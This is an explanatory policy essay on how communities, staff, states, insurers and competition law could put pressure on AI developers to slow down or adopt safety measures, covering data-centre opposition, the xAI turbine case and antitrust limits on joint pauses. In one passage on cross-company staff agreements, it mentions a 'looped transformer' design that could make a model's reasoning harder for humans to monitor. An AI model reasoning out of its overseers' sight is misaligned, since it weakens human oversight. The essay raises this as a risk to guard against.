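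A power supply is often harder to replace than the site itself. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. Losing a site with a grid connection may therefore delay a developer by much more than six months. According to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal thinks communities have considerable power to stop a $10 billion project because operators spend so much before they get permission.

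### How much have opponents stopped?

The main American counts of blocked, delayed or cancelled data center projects measure different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines projects that local opposition blocked with those it only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, which its researchers find by surveying officials, regulatory filings and local media. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped.

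| Counter | Period in 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | January to September | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | July to September | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
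| Relae | July to September | 16 projects, $64 billion | Seven denials, four zoning bans, five withdrawals |

Heatmap's total for July to September is about twice Relae's, even though both leave out projects that are only delayed. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

Projects reported as blocked may only be delayed. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion and delayed the rest. The company behind an eight-building project near Brighton, Colorado, withdrew its application but can apply again, according to The Brockovich Report. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, new zoning rules put a $1.6 billion project on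 hold without formally cancelling it, according to UA.News' *Menomonie suspends $1.6bn data center project*.

Still, cancellations have clearly increased. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Those in the third quarter of 2026 alone were worth more than all those in 2025.

Data center construction continues overall. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that companies began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter. But October was the second-biggest month on record for new construction, partly because of a 720-megawatt campus for Anthropic in West Virginia. About 58 gigawatts are under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

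Some of the delays are unrelated to residents. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a forecast that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, and lists shortages of power and grid equipment as causes alongside opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, disputes claims that half of American projects are late, though it has found serious delays at particular sites.

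### xAI's turbines

The dispute around Memphis, Tennessee, directly involves an AI developer, xAI, which supplemented grid power with gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at its first Memphis site, and the civil rights organisation NAACP said they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

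For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulators accepted that the turbines needed no permit because they would stay on flatbed trailers and so counted as "mobile". The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. According to the complaint, as reported by The Vanguard USA, there are at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, which could emit an estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

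The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming that it alone could end such suits and that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she rejected xAI's own request, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether to issue an order against it while the case continues.

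The neighbours have so far cost xAI legal fees and may have led it to remove 20 turbines, but there is little sign that they have slowed it down. xAI kept adding turbines at Southaven after the NAACP sued, according to Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of roughly $124,000 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or 0.2% of the $20 billion xAI says it is investing in Southaven. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more, because it would have to replace 495 megawatts of power.

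xAI could probably end the suit by getting permits and controlling the pollution, but it could do both without testing its models at all.

### The comparison with nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power used many of the same methods, and their effect is hard to separate from everything else that delayed the plants.

| Cause of delay | American example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Suffolk County, New York, refused in 1983 to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant | The owner agreed in 1989 to close it before it had sold any power commercially |
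| Regulation | After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the government required safety changes at plants under construction | Builders had to redo finished work |
| Finance | Around 1980, interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected | Power companies slowed or cancelled many reactors |
| Engineering | Builders started two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, with incomplete designs, and the main contractor went bankrupt in 2017 | The reactors opened about seven years late, at more than twice the planned cost |

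Shoreham was already years late and billions of dollars over budget when the county refused to cooperate, so the refusal ended the project but did not cause most of the overrun. Vogtle had long delays despite little effective opposition. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour.

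The causes of delay also overlap, because a delay that seems to come from regulation may have started with opponents. In 1971, citizens opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that made the regulator assess environmental effects properly, which also held up licences for other plants.

The methods that attracted the most attention did not always work best. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, but its first reactor still opened in 1990. Suffolk County had leverage over the owner of the Shoreham plant because the plant could not get a full licence without an approved emergency plan.

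Opponents have much less time to intervene before a data centre opens than they had with many nuclear plants. A data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios, while many nuclear plants took over a decade. An AI developer can also rent computing in another state, whereas a power company could not move a half-built reactor.

### Protests outside developers' offices

Some campaign groups make demands that are much closer to a safety rule. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until they can be made safe. In June 2025 about 60 protesters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a promise it made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the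 time.

The campaign group Stop the AI Race wants the heads of the leading developers to commit publicly to pausing if the others do. In March 2026, roughly 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, fewer than had attended the meeting about a small data centre in New Brunswick.

A march costs a developer very little. If it stops 1,000 employees from working for an hour, and each hour of work is worth $500, the developer loses $500,000. Leaving the $10 billion data centre idle for six months would cost 2,400 times as much. The loss from a march could be even smaller, because many of those employees could work from home.

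Protests may achieve more by changing opinions. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the same promise. The letter gave the complaint a much larger audience than a street protest of 60 people could. However, it imposed no penalty, and Google had published some of the information before the protest.

Protests can also recruit people with more leverage, such as engineers who could refuse to work. Most of the evidence on disruptive tactics comes from protests about other issues. When researchers surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022, they found slightly more support afterwards for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. A blockade of an AI company might help moderate groups in the same way, but it could also make staff less willing to listen.

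### What would satisfy the neighbours?

People living near data centres can impose far larger costs on developers than marchers can, but a safety concession would rarely end their opposition. In its first report, Data Center Watch found that they mostly objected to higher bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. Filing incident reports, for example, would not help a family kept awake by xAI's turbines. Some people, however, object to both data centres and AI. A photograph in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) shows a protest against both outside New York's City Hall in October.

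If a developer is sure that opponents will cost it $1.2 billion, but sees only a 5% chance that obeying a safety rule would satisfy them, obeying reduces its expected losses by only $60 million.

Local benefits are more likely to satisfy some local opponents. In Pennsylvania, a resident said developers had offered households $10,000 each to support a project, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. Other opponents would not accept a data centre on any terms, much as campaigners against GM food wanted it removed from shops.

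Loudoun County, Virginia, won a large concession this way. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there and applied in July 2026 to build four data centres. After residents objected, it agreed in October never to build any on the land. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, reports that Amazon will instead build homes and other buildings, give the county 25 acres for an arts centre and sports facilities, and pay $5 million into a housing fund. Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic, but the reported deal does not cover how anyone uses that computing.

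### Bargaining with a permit

If a government controls a permit that developers need, it can ask them to follow safety rules in return, even if residents oppose construction for other reasons. Local opposition makes each remaining permit more valuable to developers.

Texas has tried to get information from data centre companies by withholding grid connections. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the state's utility regulator asked 377 of these companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for new data centres to connect to the main state grid until officials had audited them. Any project that withholds the information is supposed to be refused a connection. WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reports that the order came "amid growing public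 backlash", but Abbott said it was to protect residents, the grid and water supplies. It is not clear how far local concerns caused the order.

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists required information on financing, power, water, ownership and effects on neighbours, but not on the safety of AI models. A state could add safety requirements, for example by connecting a data centre only if any developer training a model there had published its safety framework and filed its incident reports. The developer would know how to get the connection, and the state could withhold it without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

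Requiring a safety report in return for a building permit would work better as a state law than as a demand from a town council. The Supreme Court has held since 1987 that when a government demands property in return for a building permit, the demand must relate to the effects of the building. A safety report is not property, but a developer could still argue that a council has no authority over model testing.

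The state would also need its conditions to cover developers that rent data centres. Nscale is building the West Virginia campus for Anthropic, so a condition that bound only the owner might not bind Anthropic. The state would also lose leverage once it had approved a connection, unless it could suspend the connection later. Requiring the owner to renew a permit each year would preserve that leverage, although a state might hesitate to shut down a data centre in use.

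Developers could avoid the condition by building elsewhere or generating their own power. The Texas pause already exempts projects that do not connect to the grid, which could encourage more companies to use turbines as xAI did. Joint action by states would make the condition harder to avoid. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and these states have 41% of the country's planned data centre capacity. They would lose tax revenue when a developer refused the condition. In Loudoun County, data centres provide about 39% of the budget.

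Even if a state won a safety commitment, people living next to the site might see the bargain as a way to force an unwanted building on them, so the state would probably also have to settle their complaints about noise, water and bills.

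## Acting together, and the problem of rival developers

A state that attaches safety conditions to its permits may lose data centres to states that don't. Similarly, if staff, customers or neighbours impose a cost on one developer, it may lose business, researchers or its technical lead to a rival, as ChatGPT may have lost some business to Claude during the QuitGPT boycott. A rival that gains in this way may be less careful. This is the most serious objection to relying on direct costs, because it applies to all of them.

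### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the developer.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if B hurries. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the "intense competitive pressure" that developers' staff described in their "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July.

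Now suppose that either developer would lose 4 by hurrying, because staff would strike or customers would leave. If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets −1 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, and neither incurs the loss.

If only A faces the cost, A becomes careful but B still hurries, so the public is still at risk. B is also now winning, because its payoff rises from 3 to 8 while A's falls from 3 to 1.

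The cost also has to be above 3 to remove the temptation to hurry. A cost of 2.5 on each developer would stop them from both hurrying, but one could still get 5.5 by hurrying while the other was careful.

A direct cost should therefore reach the whole industry. This doesn't require a campaign against every company, as long as the cost depends on what a developer does rather than which developer it is. For example, a bank that buys only from developers that file their incident reports imposes a cost on any developer that fails to file. A boycott of one named company imposes no cost on the rivals that take over its business.

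In this game, pressure on only one developer also doubles its gain from a law that binds both, but gives its rival a reason to oppose that law. A law that made both developers careful would give each a payoff of 5. Without any private cost, each would gain 2 from the law. If only A faces the cost, A would gain 4 and B would lose 3.

### How developers behaved after slowing down alone

In 2026, several developers offered to slow down if others did. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Altman made a similar offer to his staff in September.

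In the game, such an offer works if each developer can see what the other is doing and respond quickly. Neither can then get 8 for long, so the choice is between 5 and 3. This is one reason Amodei's September essay began with a proposal to place outside evaluators in each company, who could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company was keeping its promises (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

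The developers' lobbying partly fits the prediction that a company bearing a cost alone will support a rule for everyone. In August OpenAI slowed its work on a new model, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three weeks later OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). After another pause in September, OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost" and said it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

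Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without it, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and proposed a law that would make leading developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Amodei is willing to accept a wait at least four times as long if his rivals must accept it too.

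Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Developer B would do the same, although these releases don't show that Google skipped any precaution. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call to slow down either. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their own models.

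But this is indirect evidence about private pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly imposed these delays on themselves. Anthropic has asked for regulation since 2023, so the recent delay can't explain its position. OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigned against the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

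Critics argue instead that large developers want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue at its July run rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. OpenAI responds that the rules should cover only the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable models.

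Slowing down alone is also easier than it is in the game, since both companies did it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer that fears a theft or another break-in has its own reasons to be careful. Competition among developers can even spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also pushes others to race towards more powerful models.

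### What competition law allows each group to do

People or companies often have to agree to act together to impose a cost on the whole industry, and competition law limits such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, without considering any justification. For most others, they weigh the benefits and harms. A defendant that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

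| Group | What its members can usually do together | What they risk breaking the law by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Users and campaigners | Boycott a company for a political aim | Using violence, or boycotting to raise their own fees |
| Employees | Organise and strike over their working conditions | Joining with an employer to restrict its competitors |
| Business customers and suppliers | Support a law that would require each of them to act | Agreeing with competitors to refuse a developer |
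| Insurers | Share data on losses and agree on policy wording | Refusing unrelated cover to force a change |
| Investors | Vote for the same resolution | Using shares in competing companies to cut their output |
| Developers | Lobby and share technical safety information | Agreeing to slow down |

**Boycotts.** In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued, and Mississippi's courts held the boycotters liable for the merchants' lost earnings. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott, so the merchants could recover only what they had lost through violence. Subscribers who boycott a developer for breaking a safety rule would have a strong claim to the same protection.

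People who boycott to earn more have much less protection. In 1983 about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases defending people who could not afford a lawyer. They wanted the city to raise their fees, and it gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled that this was illegal price-fixing, even if higher fees would have improved poor people's defence. Freelance data labellers who jointly refused work until their pay rose could face the same argument. But they might be covered by workers' exemption from competition law, which a federal appeals court applied to self-employed jockeys in 2022.

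**Staff.** The exemption dates from the Clayton Act of 1914, and later laws and rulings extended it. Under a 1941 Supreme Court ruling, a union is generally exempt if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court held that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with some employers to impose terms on others. OpenAI's staff therefore could not safely agree with OpenAI's management to hold back Anthropic.

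**Customers and suppliers.** Courts might not allow companies such as banks or cloud providers to agree to cut off a developer, even one that had violated SB 53. In 1941, a group of dressmakers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could not organise such a boycott even if the copying was illegal. If the law required each company to cut off the developer, they would not need an agreement.

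**Insurers.** The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from federal competition law where states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. The Supreme Court explained in 1993 that insurers are not boycotting anyone when they agree on the terms of a policy, but they are when they refuse unrelated business to force a change. Insurers could therefore probably agree to cover AI accidents only for developers that had published a safety framework, but they could not agree to refuse fire insurance on a developer's offices until it published one. The jointly owned insurer proposed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* could set the same conditions for all the largest developers without an agreement between competing insurers.

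**Investors.** Shareholders can vote the same way, but large fund managers have become cautious about acting together. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. A judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025.

### Agreements among developers

Developers can most directly slow the whole industry, but they also face the greatest legal risk in doing so. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume after dealing with the danger.

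If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low. A formal agreement is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a deal to restrict output. Felstead sees separate contracts with a shared auditor as easier to defend, though still risky. Binding commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also help a claimant prove that an illegal agreement existed.

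Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. A professional society banned competitive bidding by engineers, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Even an informal show of unity can bring a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the company leaders' public replies to Amodei's essay were part of an illegal agreement that made paid subscriptions less valuable (The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Such suits add to the cost of complying for a developer considering a joint pause.

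By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect large companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks and adds that official guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyber threats but does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

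Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions more than the law required, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts. A pact between AI developers to do only the legal minimum on safety could be illegal for the same reason.

Developers are still allowed to lobby together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors can jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If Congress then required every developer to stop at a certain danger level, developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so Felstead thinks the legal problem would largely disappear.

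### Agreements between staff at different companies

Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that staff could make the agreements that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that repeats more of its processing internally and could make a model's reasoning harder for humans to monitor. Altman says Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff organisation then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, each company would face a strike for building one, and neither would have to fear that the other will race ahead.

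In the game, this imposes the cost of 4 on both developers, but only if both believe the threat. If each sees a 60% chance that its staff would strike, the expected cost is 2.4, which is less than the 3 it could gain by hurrying while its rival was careful. The chance would have to be above 75% to outweigh that gain. Staff organisations are far from making a strike seem that likely, since none has yet shown that it could stop work at a leading developer.

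Alexander accepts that this example may be on the edge of legality. It would be harder to defend if the two chief executives had quietly encouraged it, because the staff would look like a cover for an agreement between their employers. It would be easier to defend if the demand were about working conditions, such as the staffing of safety teams. Each group should also strike only against its own employer. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court later ruled this an illegal boycott of companies that had no dispute with them.

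Staff would also have to know what the other company was building. They are better placed than outsiders to find out, but telling a rival's staff about their own company's work could break their duty of confidentiality, and OpenAI has already dismissed three safety researchers over its rules on sensitive information. Staff could avoid sharing confidential information by agreeing on demands whose results are public, such as admitting outside evaluators by a certain date.

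An agreement between two companies' staff would not stop Meta or a Chinese developer from building the model. Alexander hopes it could still give governments a starting point for a wider rule.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Most of the groups that can pressure American developers have little influence over Chinese ones, whose staff, investors and insurers are mostly in China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

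These gaps are larger than they sound. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If Chinese models follow the same path, those six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leading models can, and those 12 months behind can handle tasks an eighth as long.

A six-week delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a 12-month lead. If developers had to wait 90 days with each new generation of models, and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations.

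The lead would probably shrink more slowly than that, because some competitors learn by copying. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese companies that extract results from American models to improve their own (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)). If American developers released new models later, their imitators would have less to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the technology themselves.

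A race between a leader and a follower also differs from a game between equals. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips, but if the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with China could matter more. Chinese state media have attacked his plan as an attempt to hold China back.

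Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained model for anyone to download, are even harder to influence. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Business customers could refuse to use these models, and hosting sites could refuse to distribute them. But a developer can't recall copies that people already have, and it loses little if people who use them for free stop.

OpenAI argues that most open-weight models compete on cost rather than at the frontier, and that frontier safety rules should not become an indirect way to restrict them. But if open-weight models lag the frontier by six to 12 months, a dangerous ability in today's best models could appear within a year in a model that anyone can download. A rule that binds only the leading American developers would then give defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws that a new model could exploit.

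Foreign competition matters more for some rules than for others. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident on time would hardly affect an American developer's lead. A long wait before each new model could reduce that lead, and private pressure for such a wait would be the most likely to help developers it could not reach.
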